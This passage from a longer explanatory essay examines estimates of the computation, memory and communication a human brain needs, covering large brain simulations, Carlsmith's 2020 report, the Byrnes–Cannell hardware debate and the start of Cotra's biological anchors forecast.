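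The volunteers' computers simulated neurons with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane. The project reached 100 billion neurons in July 2008 and had passed 700 billion by April 2009, about eight times the number in a human brain. It reported 7,119 participants in January 2010. Its website disappeared after November of that year, and the project did not produce a thinking machine.

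The neuron count overstates how advanced the project was. BOINC normally gives each computer a separate job and collects the results later, which works well when a problem splits into independent pieces. But neurons in a brain influence one another within milliseconds, and home internet connections are too slow to carry that many signals that quickly. The hundreds of billions of neurons are therefore unlikely to have worked as a single network.

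### Why none of them thought

These simulations lacked detailed information about a real brain. The K computer's team connected its neurons at random, because the purpose was to test the software and the machine. Izhikevich's model followed the general anatomy of the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to the cortex. Storing its 10^15 connections would have taken far too much memory, so his program generated each one again whenever it was needed. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that modellers of the time didn't base their networks on scans and drew the differences between neurons from random distributions. Fudan's team did use magnetic resonance scans of a living person's brain, but these can show only bundles of fibres between regions, not single synapses.

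A brain-sized network with random synaptic strengths contains nothing that a brain has learned. Dettmers, whose own estimate treats the brain as far more complex than these models do, made the same point: "Brain simulations have no memories." He also complained that modellers test a simulation by checking whether its activity looks like recordings from a brain. A model of the visual system that could recognise pictures would be much better evidence of progress towards AI.

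A simulated brain could in principle start out ignorant and learn, as a baby does. That requires the right rules for changing synapses, and *Large Brain Simulations*, a description of Izhikevich's work, notes that the human-sized version had "no plasticity", meaning that its synapses couldn't change. Simulating one year of experience would take 4.3 million years at the speed of the 2005 run, and 2,400 years on the K computer. The learner would also need a body and surroundings, but these would take far less computing power than the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s.

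A complete wiring diagram wouldn't be enough either. Biologists have known how the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* are wired since the 1980s. Yet in Nautilus' *The Big Problem With Big Science Ventures*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch admitted, "We don't have a complete model of this tiny organism." Computing power was not the obstacle, since Sandberg and Bostrom had judged in 2008 that modest clusters could already run compartment models of the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* divides emulation into two largely independent problems: scanning the brain and turning the scan into a working model, which it calls "functionalization". A scan can show that two neurons connect without revealing exactly how one affects the other, or how experience changes that effect.

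Brain-sized hardware is therefore not enough for AGI, which also needs the right program. The worm is better evidence for this than the human-sized runs, because researchers already knew the worm's wiring and had far more computing power than they needed to simulate it.

Nobody has yet given a spiking model the wiring, synaptic strengths and learning rules of a human brain, so nobody knows whether such a model would think. The failure of existing simulations to think is therefore no evidence that thinking needs more computing power or more biological detail. If such a model did think, the computing power it used would be only an upper limit on what AGI needs, since estimates such as Carlsmith's cover only what is needed to match the brain's abilities.

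## Four ways to estimate one brain: Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted to know when AI systems might match people at various tasks. Carlsmith, who is not a neuroscientist, consulted more than 30 experts and describes his figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

### What "enough" means

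Carlsmith estimates a rate of computation, in FLOP/s, that would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task the human brain can. For example, the computer might have an hour to read a description of a complex software problem and write code that solves it, or a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*. It has to be able to learn, because brains can pick up new skills, but it doesn't have to be conscious.

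Carlsmith considers the idea of a single rate "equivalent" to the brain poorly defined, and he doesn't look for one. Similarly, no single number of bricks is equivalent to a steel bridge, though a builder could work out how many would be enough for a brick bridge across the same river.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. He gives less than a 10% chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10^21. The first statement is weaker than it may sound, since it allows almost even odds that 10^15 is too little. He reached these judgements by weighing four methods:

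| Method | Starting point | Result (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between brain cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's retina figure | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Image-recognition networks | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | The brain's energy supply | at most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Comparison with one chip | 10^14 or less |
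| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

### Counting signals between cells

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. It assumes that events inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

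With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 impulses per second, the brain has 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each, a range that includes Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOP, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Goriely's 2024 work on neuron numbers and the 2025 review of the brain's energy use give little reason to change this range.

The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. That can take as much computation as the synapses, because a program may have to update every neuron each millisecond. The cost depends on the model of the neuron:

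| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1 millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |
| Seven-layer network that imitates a detailed neuron | 10^7 | 1 millisecond | 10^21 |

Carlsmith uses the first three rows as his range and suspects that the Hodgkin–Huxley model already has more detail than necessary. Simple models can predict the activity of real neurons fairly well. In a living animal, one predicted about 90% of the activity of a cell that relays signals from the eye to the cortex. Another predicted only 60% of the impulses of a cortical neuron in a dish. Many of these tests inject current into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites. It's also unclear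 how accurate a model has to be. Carlsmith points out that someone could predict the volume and turn-taking of a conversation quite well without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

Learning is one of the largest uncertainties because nobody knows what rules the brain uses. A simple rule that adjusts a synapse according to the activity on either side of it might take 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, takes about twice as much computation as running a network that doesn't learn. Some physical changes are too slow to matter much. In adult mice, for example, only 3–5% of the tiny spines that carry synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith budgets up to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, which again gives at most 10^17 FLOP/s.

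The three ranges match partly because of how Carlsmith built them. He started with one FLOP per synaptic event and added a margin of 10 to 100 times for complications, so their agreement isn't independent support for the total.

### Scaling up from parts that computers can imitate

The functional method takes the computing power needed to imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. His figure counted only the detection of edges and movement, but Carlsmith notes that the retina also anticipates motion, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump between points.

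Newer models are meant to capture all of this at once by predicting the impulses that leave the eye. Carlsmith used two neural networks trained on the responses of retinal cells to natural images. The first network's predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the responses of salamander cells, compared with 0.8 between the cells' own responses to repeated viewings. The second captured about 80% of the explainable variation in primate cells. The networks imply roughly 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s, respectively, for each of the million cells whose fibres form the optic nerve, compared with 1,000 on Moravec's figures. The whole retina would then take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses neurons, mass, volume, synapses or energy, which gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

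These are the highest figures from the functional method, and they are uncertain. The salamander network used about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s in a typical experiment on 5 to 15 cells, or about 2 × 10^9 per cell. Because the cells share most of the network, extending it to 2,500 cells would barely raise the total, and the figure per cell would fall to 10^7. Carlsmith used this lower figure per cell but didn't know how such a network would scale to a million cells. Networks that recognise objects in larger, full-colour images need only about 10^10 FLOP/s, which suggests that the retina networks do a lot of unnecessary arithmetic.

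Another estimate starts from image recognition. EfficientNet-B2, a network that could sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, used 10^9 FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so keeping up with them would take 10^10 FLOP/s. Scaling this up requires two more numbers: how much of the visual cortex's capacity this kind of task uses, and how much larger the network would have to be to match human vision fully. Such networks made mistakes people don't make, especially on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

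For his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumed that image recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01–0.1% of the brain's, and that a fully human-level network would need 100 times the computation. That gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain. His other assumptions give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith admits that the inputs are largely invented. The first, the share of the visual cortex that an image classifier replaces, may not have a true value, because the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning. He treats the result only as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low.

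### The energy limit

The limit method uses physics to look for a ceiling. Erasing a bit means putting a physical memory into a known state whatever it held before. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, sets the minimum energy that this must release as heat:

minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, T is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The brain operates at about 310 kelvin, so the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

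20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second

An ordinary FLOP turns two numbers into one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits. With 8-bit numbers, an ideal computer running on the brain's power could therefore perform at most about 10^21 FLOP/s. Practical circuits erase many more bits in the intermediate steps. One efficient design for 8-bit multiplication erases 512 bits, which would reduce the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

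The brain doesn't have to work by performing FLOP, however. In theory, a machine can carry out a long computation while erasing very little information, if it keeps enough to run every step backwards. If the brain did this, matching it could take more FLOP/s than the number of bits it erases each second. Michael Frank, who works on such reversible computers, told Carlsmith that some processes in the brain might come close to this ideal. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel thought the brain probably erases a great deal. Riedel noted that to decide which way to dodge a flying rock, the brain has to discard nearly all the information in trillions of photons.

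The brain's actual energy use provides a more convincing argument. A typical cortical impulse releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. The brain's energy-carrying molecule, ATP, releases about 36 times the minimum, and the brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. On that assumption, 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s would be enough. If matching the brain took 10^21 FLOP/s, each ATP molecule would have to power the equivalent of five FLOP. As Carlsmith acknowledges, this argument hardly depends on Landauer's principle. It rests on an informed judgement about how efficient cells can be, so it doesn't set a strict physical limit.

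### Estimating computation from communication

The fourth method, which Carlsmith only sketches, starts from how much information moves around the brain. Arithmetic units are wasted if data can't reach them fast enough, so an efficient machine should balance computation and communication.

Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 10^9 bytes per second over long distances and 10^11 between nearby neurons. The V100, an older Nvidia chip, moves 3 × 10^11 bytes per second to and from other chips and 10^12 to and from its own memory, while performing 10^14 FLOP/s. If the brain has a similar ratio of computation to communication, it should need no more computation than the chip performs. Comparing memory instead would suggest that matching the brain takes thousands of chips.

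AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s and also draws on traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer passes information across a large network. Treating each synaptic event as one traversal gives the brain 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers performed roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

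This is at least a hundred times the figure from the chip comparison. Both results are weak evidence, because the ratio of arithmetic to communication varies between generations of computers and evolution faced different constraints from chip designers.

### How the experts disagreed

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought something like an integrate-and-fire model, in which a neuron adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold, would be adequate. Chris Eliasmith had built networks of such neurons that could recognise numbers. Others were far more cautious. Open Philanthropy's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, quotes Erik De Schutter's view that the brain "works because it is so complicated". Eric Jonas said he could imagine computation in a single cell that was several orders of magnitude more complex than what he could have imagined 20 years earlier.

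Carlsmith suspects that much of this disagreement is about where the burden of proof lies. Some researchers start with a simple model and want evidence before adding detail, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out. Researchers can't settle this with existing data, because they can't record every input to a neuron in a living brain. Eve Marder, who studies a small circuit that controls a crab's stomach, added that nobody can tell whether a simplification has lost something essential without knowing what the circuit has to do. Researchers don't yet know this for most of the brain.

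Carlsmith replies that deciding how to do neuroscience is different from betting on its eventual findings. A researcher may have good reason to study every detail, even if most turn out not to matter. But Carlsmith didn't try to make his own sample of opinion representative, and he thinks the way he found his interviewees probably favoured people sympathetic to lower figures.

### Could the brain need much more?

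Dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to work out when neurons fire, and they account for much of Dettmers's high estimate. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced electrical spikes five to ten times as often as cell bodies did.

The seven-layer network in the table above shows how much compute this could take. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. An accurate match took about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. Much of the difficulty came from one type of receptor in the dendrites. When the researchers removed its effects, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

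Carlsmith takes this result seriously but doubts that the brain needs so much computation. Beniaguev's team thought that a smaller network might well do the same job, and the brain may not depend on the exact voltages and impulse times that their network had to predict. The computation needed to predict a system also doesn't show how much useful computation the system performs. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to predict it. The energy figures also count against the estimate, because at 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s each ATP molecule would have to power the equivalent of ten FLOP, a hundred times the most that Christiano thought plausible.

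Dario Amodei, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the tree structure of dendrites limits how much computation they can add, because each branch combines only its own inputs before passing on the result. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding each one takes 1 FLOP, and deciding the output from the total takes another 10. The whole calculation then takes 1,010 FLOP. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own 10-FLOP step, raises this to only 1,120. Even a separate branch for every input would raise it only about elevenfold.

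Carlsmith points out a gap in this argument. It assumes that the computer processes every input at every step, while his own estimate counts only the impulses that arrive. If the program has to update the branches every millisecond whether or not anything has arrived, those updates could make up most of the computation. With 100 branches per neuron and 10 FLOP for each update, the total for the brain would be 10^17 FLOP/s, which is the top of his range.

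Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, could also contribute. In zebrafish, some of them appear to add up evidence that the animal's current actions are failing and then change its behaviour, though biologists used to think glia mainly supported neurons. The brain has about one glial cell per neuron, not ten as textbooks once claimed. If modelling a glial cell takes as much computation as modelling a neuron, glia would no more than roughly double the total. They also use little energy, with one estimate giving the average non-neuronal cell about 3% of a neuron's consumption. The main reason glia might still add more is that a single human astrocyte, the best-studied type of glial cell, may influence about two million synapses, so the average glial cell could take more computation to model than the average neuron.

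Unknown molecular processes are harder to rule out. Synapses contain complex chemistry, and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain might learn by adjusting its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles into a cell. These channels far outnumber synapses. Carlsmith's main reply is that many chemical processes are slow. Some take seconds, and switching on a gene takes minutes. Neurons also release certain signalling molecules only after several hundred impulses, and these molecules spread to whole groups of cells instead of carrying a separate message to each. A computer could update such signals much less often than ordinary synapses.

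A slow change can depend on fast events, so speed isn't a complete answer. For example, one form of learning depends on differences of a few milliseconds in the timing of impulses. Rosa Cao also pointed out that a computer has to calculate the interactions between proteins that happen in the brain without any extra effort. Carlsmith accepts that such processes could raise the figure, but argues that being unable to rule this out is no reason to make it the best guess. He also relies on most neuroscientists treating these mechanisms as secondary, which is weaker support because researchers tend to build theories around what their instruments can measure.

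### Could the brain need much less?

Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger overall. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain may compensate by using many of them to represent the same quantity. Researchers have found that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons. A digital computer has no such noise to overcome, so it might need to calculate only the shared quantities. Modelling groups of neurons in this way could take less than 10^13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith says he would investigate this first if he had more time.

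Noise could instead be useful to the brain, and a model would then have to include, for example, the randomness in whether a synapse releases its chemicals. Carlsmith thinks a computer could imitate this with little computation by drawing from a simple probability distribution. De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complicated ways.

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet a few people born without one reportedly have only mild intellectual impairments. Carlsmith doesn't cut his estimate by 80% for this reason, because the cerebellum makes up only about 10% of the brain's mass and probably has a much smaller share of its synapses than of its neurons. Some skilled tasks, such as neurosurgery, may also depend on it.

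Counting a computer's parts can greatly overestimate the compute needed to match it. A V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting synaptic events could overestimate the compute needed to match the brain in the same way. But engineers know the chip's true figure only because they designed it, and nobody has an equivalent description of the brain. The size of the correction is therefore still unknown, and a simplified model might not do everything a brain can do.

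## Memory and communication: why one graphics card or a thousand

A machine that runs something like a brain must store the connections and move signals among them as well as do arithmetic, and computers are much better at calculating than at moving data. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), a summary of the twice-yearly supercomputer ranking, reports that the Chinese supercomputer LineShine performs 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 2,200 brain-equivalents, on HPL, a benchmark that consists mostly of dense arithmetic. On HPCG, which works with tables that are mostly zeros and spends much of its time fetching data, LineShine performs 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 22 brain-equivalents. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, is also about 99% slower on HPCG than on HPL, going by the results in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

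### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

The brain's range in traversed edges per second (TEPS) comes from AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*. TEPS is the score on the Graph 500 benchmark, in which a computer builds a huge random network of points joined by lines, or "edges". The computer then picks 64 starting points and follows edges outwards from each one until it has reached every point it can. Neighbouring points may be anywhere in memory, so the score depends mainly on how fast the machine can fetch and pass on data. According to SPEC's *854.graph500_s*, the benchmark began as a way to help the US Department of Defense buy computers for data-heavy tasks that arithmetic benchmarks did not cover.

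A brain can't run the benchmark, so AI Impacts counts synaptic events instead:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 impulses per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

Most of the range comes from the firing rate, which varies by a factor of 20. This measure avoids having to decide how many FLOP to assign to a synaptic event. Impulses carry nearly all of the brain's long-distance communication, and researchers can count them.

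AI Impacts intends its result as a lower limit on the communication needed to simulate neurons and their connections. The estimate leaves out signals within a neuron and assumes that an impulse carries about as much information as one traversal. It also treats the benchmark's network as comparable to the brain's, although a point in the benchmark has about 32 links and a neuron has several thousand. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little because the time a search takes depends mainly on the total number of links. The brain may even be the easier case if its connections are mostly local, since the benchmark's random links can lead anywhere.

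In 2014 the record was about 24 trillion TEPS, near the bottom of the brain's estimated range. By June 2025 Japan's Fugaku had reached about 204 trillion (RIKEN, 2025). That November a cluster of 8,192 H100 chips took first place with 410 trillion, according to NVIDIA, which makes the chips. This is in the upper part of AI Impacts' range for the brain, and five to eight times the estimate based on the brain's average firing rate. But the network the cluster traversed had only 35 trillion edges, between a fifth and a ninth of the brain's likely number of synapses.

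The cost has fallen more slowly than AI Impacts expected. At 2014 prices, matching the brain's TEPS would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that TEPS per dollar would grow tenfold every four years, cutting the cost to $100 an hour in about seven to thirteen years. Even if an H100 rented for $1 an hour, matching the brain at the record cluster's performance would cost about $360 to $12,800 an hour. The cost would have fallen 13-fold in 11 years, while the forecast implied a drop of more than 500-fold. A smaller cluster might be better value, because long-distance traffic makes the largest machines inefficient.

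### Byrnes: one gaming card

Byrnes, whose recount cut Dettmers's figure by a factor of 50,000, thinks neither arithmetic nor memory will require a large machine. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), he gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 graphics card is enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. By "human-level" he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, a higher standard than AGI. His estimate allows for three years of improvements after the method becomes widely known, so the first such system could need far more hardware.

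Byrnes estimates the arithmetic by narrowing Carlsmith's count to between 10^13 and 10^14 synaptic events per second and allowing one FLOP for each. He calls the resulting 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. The card performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 83% of that bound.

Byrnes considers the bound conservative because a programmer who understood the brain's method wouldn't have to simulate neurons, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers without simulating the transistors of a pocket calculator. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to emulate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, whose clock was a thousand times faster, although less exact emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that understanding the brain's method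 would reduce the computation needed by a factor of perhaps 100, but admits that he doesn't justify the number. As with Carlsmith's chip comparison, these savings depend on someone already knowing what the original machine was calculating.

Byrnes estimates the brain's memory by comparing it with a large language model. He guesses that about 10% of the cortex mainly stores the kind of information that such a model also contains, such as vocabulary, entomology and celebrity gossip. He also guesses that engineers could compress GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, to about 100 gigabytes, and that it would still hold a hundred times as much of this information as any person. A person would therefore store about 1 gigabyte in a tenth of the cortex, which implies 10 gigabytes, or about 10^11 bits, for all of it. Spread across 10^14 synapses, that is about a thousandth of a bit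 per synapse.

As a check, he notes that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate the same amount. Neither calculation is very reliable. A commenter objected that the first one assumes a 2022 language model already has enough capacity for human-level language, and that how much capacity it needs is the hardest part of the question.

If 10 gigabytes is right, the card can probably read its memory fast enough too. It reads 10^12 bytes per second, so it could go through everything the person knows 100 times a second. Byrnes doubts that thinking requires even that much. People often fail to make a connection until someone reminds them of a detail, which suggests that most memories stay inactive during any one thought.

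Memory also limits how far the hardware could shrink. Yudkowsky has said a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts it because that chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little to hold the knowledge a mind needs in a complicated world.

Byrnes published two corrections in June 2024. The first concerned people with exceptional memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books might compress to about 3 gigabytes, and Peek also remembered phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes therefore raised his limit on what a person stores to 100 gigabytes, but kept his 75%, saying he had already left room for errors of this size. The true amount may still fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, but the revised limit is now too high to establish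 that.

His second correction was that he had confused how much useful information a brain has stored with how much it could store. A learner may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of many weak hypotheses, nearly all false, until evidence builds up for one. This would explain why engineers often get a better small model by training a large one and compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

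### Storing every synapse

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the physics of computing, bases his memory estimate on storing the brain's synapses. In *Brain Efficiency*, he multiplies 2 × 10^14 synapses by 5 bits each to get 10^15 bits, ten thousand times Byrnes's original figure. He gets the same number by estimating the information in a lifetime of experience. A person takes in about 10 billion moments of a fifth of a second each, and the image in each moment compresses to about 10^5 bits. Cannell thinks the match is probably not a coincidence, because a learning machine needs to store at least the history of what it has observed.

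That is doubtful for people, who forget most of what they see. The 5-bit figure comes from measurements of how precisely synapses vary in size, so it is an estimate of how much a synapse could hold if it stored something independent of its neighbours. The measurements don't show how much of that capacity the brain fills with knowledge.

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same storage requirement as Cannell's. At one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, the network takes up 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes. A machine that TOP500 (2026) lists as installed in 2026 uses Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, so storing the network would take:

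10^14 ÷ (1.41 × 10^11) ≈ 710 chips

| What the computer stores | Size | RTX 4090 cards (24 GB) | H200 chips (141 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's 2023 limit | 10 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Byrnes's 2024 limit | 100 GB | 5 | 1 |
| 10^14 synapses at one byte each | 100 TB | 4,200 | 710 |
| Cannell's 10^15 bits | 125 TB | 5,200 | 890 |

The arithmetic needs far fewer chips than storing the connections does. One commenter on Byrnes's post assumed 68 trillion connections and updated every one a thousand times a second, whether or not an impulse had arrived. The calculations would take 17 H100 chips, but the connections would fill 68 terabytes, the combined memory of 850 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

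### Cannell: a thousand cards and a thousand copies

Cannell estimates that a single graphics chip from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 chips together could store the network, and they would have enough arithmetic capacity to run about 1,000 copies of it at once.

The copies take little extra time because these chips compute much faster than they read from memory. Cannell puts a 2022 chip at up to 10^15 low-precision operations per second, but only about 10^12 bytes per second from its main memory. It can therefore do about 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A chip running a single copy fetches the strength of a connection, uses it once and waits for the next, while a chip running 1,000 copies can use each strength 1,000 times. This works only while the copies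 have the same connections. If each one learned from its own experiences, the machine would have to store their differences as well.

On average, then, each mind takes about one chip, close to what Byrnes expects. But the two estimates differ on the smallest machine that could run even one mind.

Cannell made two further objections in the comments on Byrnes's post. He accepted 10^14 synaptic events per second as a reasonable middle estimate, but pointed out that they are sparse: most possible connections don't exist, and most of those that do are idle at any moment. A graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers. To use that speed, the program would have to fill in the missing connections with zeros and update everything 100 times a second. Cannell allows ten table entries for every real synapse, which gives:

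10^15 entries × 100 updates per second = 10^17 FLOP/s

This is a thousand times Byrnes's figure. The program could instead process only the real events. It would have to fetch about one byte per event, or 10^14 bytes per second, which is the combined memory bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090 cards.

The Graph 500 record provides some evidence on this point, since the benchmark is also a sparse network with little arithmetic. Each of the 8,192 chips handled about 5 × 10^10 edges per second, although an H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP/s on dense arithmetic. At that edge rate, the brain's 5 to 9 × 10^13 synaptic events per second would take between 1,000 and 1,800 chips. This probably overestimates the number needed, because the benchmark's random links send so much traffic between chips. The result still supports Cannell's view that a computer following the brain's wiring event by event needs something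 like a thousand chips, even though the useful arithmetic would occupy less than a tenth of one.

### Does the brain's efficiency settle it?

Cannell defends keeping the full-sized network as part of a larger argument that the brain is already close to the physical limits for a machine with its power supply. He estimates that sending signals through the brain's wiring takes at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and that the calculations at its synapses take about the same. Since he puts the whole brain's power at about 10 watts, the brain would have little room for improvement without becoming smaller.

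Conventional chips use much more energy because they keep memory and arithmetic apart. Cannell takes a brain-sized network of 10^15 bits and assumes that each bit travels 3 centimetres (3 × 10^7 nanometres) from memory to the processor, at 10^-19 joules per nanometre. Reading the network once takes:

10^15 × 3 × 10^7 × 10^-19 = 3,000 joules

A conventional machine that fetches every connection strength from memory 100 times a second would use 300 kilowatts. In the brain, each synapse stores its own strength and does its calculation in the same place, so only the neurons' outputs have to travel long distances, and these are about 10,000 times fewer than the connections. A conventional machine can run many copies of the network at once and share the energy used in fetching between them, and Cannell expects this to take about 1 kilowatt per copy.

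Outsiders were slow to check this physics. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* offered money for a careful review because its author was impressed by the analysis but couldn't judge whether it was correct.

Even if Cannell is right about the physics, efficiency at 10 watts doesn't determine how much memory a computer needs at a kilowatt. Cannell says that with a fixed amount of power, a designer can have a large memory that runs slowly or a small one that runs fast. The brain is an extreme case of a large, slow memory. Byrnes replied that energy hardly matters to the economics, because a machine that used a thousand times as much power as the brain would cost about $2 an hour in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than the minimum wage where he lives.

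### Compressed knowledge or a fast working circuit

Cannell agrees that the brain's knowledge probably compresses to much less than 10^14 bytes, but he denies that this reveals the size of an efficient circuit. In his view, compact storage requires extra computation. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene, but the computer has to use all the network's parameters to work out the colour of any one point. He thinks the brain is like a large lookup table, which takes up much more memory but lets the computer find the colour by reading only a few entries.

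Byrnes thinks a computer can avoid much of the brain's duplication. The visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of small patches, each covering a different part of the scene, and each patch has to learn to detect edges separately. An image-recognition program stores one edge detector and applies it everywhere, which is good evidence that a computer can sometimes do the same work with far fewer stored numbers. But the visual cortex is only about 18% of the neocortex, and Byrnes says he has no equally neat explanation for most of the rest. He suggests that a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses, because synapses calculate as well as store. A computer could store the fact once and look it up each time, but as Cannell points out, the lookups would then compete for the card's limited memory speed.

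Byrnes and Cannell also compared GPT-3 with the parts of the cortex that handle language. If compact storage required much more computation, GPT-3 should need far more arithmetic than the brain for a similar amount of thinking. Byrnes assumed that the language areas perform a tenth of 10^14 FLOP/s and that one thought lasts 0.3 seconds, which gives 3 × 10^12 FLOP per thought. He estimated that a pass through GPT-3 and back takes a tenth as much, 3 × 10^11 FLOP. Cannell thought about 8 × 10^11 was more accurate. His figure is more plausible, because a pass in one direction already takes about two FLOP for each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, or 3.5 × 10^11 in total. Cannell also thought the brain's figure could be ten times lower, so he considered GPT-3 and the brain roughly equal.

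This is evidence against a large penalty, at least for language. But nobody has shown that a pass through GPT-3 accomplishes as much as 0.3 seconds of human thought, and a more capable model might need to be much larger.

Cannell's better argument is about learning. GPT-3 trained on hundreds of times more text than a person ever encounters, and he thinks the brain can learn from so little because its network is so much larger. Byrnes partly accepts this in his second correction, where he grants that a learner benefits from far more capacity than it needs to store what it finally knows. He still thinks the spare capacity is used in less than 1% of synaptic events, so a finished system could do most of its thinking with a small, compressed store. But an AGI must be able to learn new skills after its training ends, and nobody has measured how much capacity that takes. If it takes most of the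 brain's synapses, a single gaming card has far too little memory, even if the thinking itself requires little arithmetic.

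## From running a brain to training one: Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec, Carlsmith and Byrnes all estimated what it takes to run a mind that already exists, but an artificial mind must first be trained. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, started from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and estimated how much computation the training might take. Her draft report shaped much of the later debate about when AGI would arrive.

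Cotra defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI that, once many copies were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by raising economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. This isn't quite the same as AGI, but she thinks a single model could probably have that effect only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as a person, so in practice the two are close.

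The forecast first estimates how much training compute a transformative model would need with 2020 algorithms, then the year in which a developer could afford that much. Only the first estimate uses biology, through six "biological anchors", which are quantities from nature that might indicate how much training is enough.

### A human lifetime

The simplest anchor is the computation a brain performs while its owner grows up. Cotra allows a billion seconds, or about 32 years, from birth to peak productivity:

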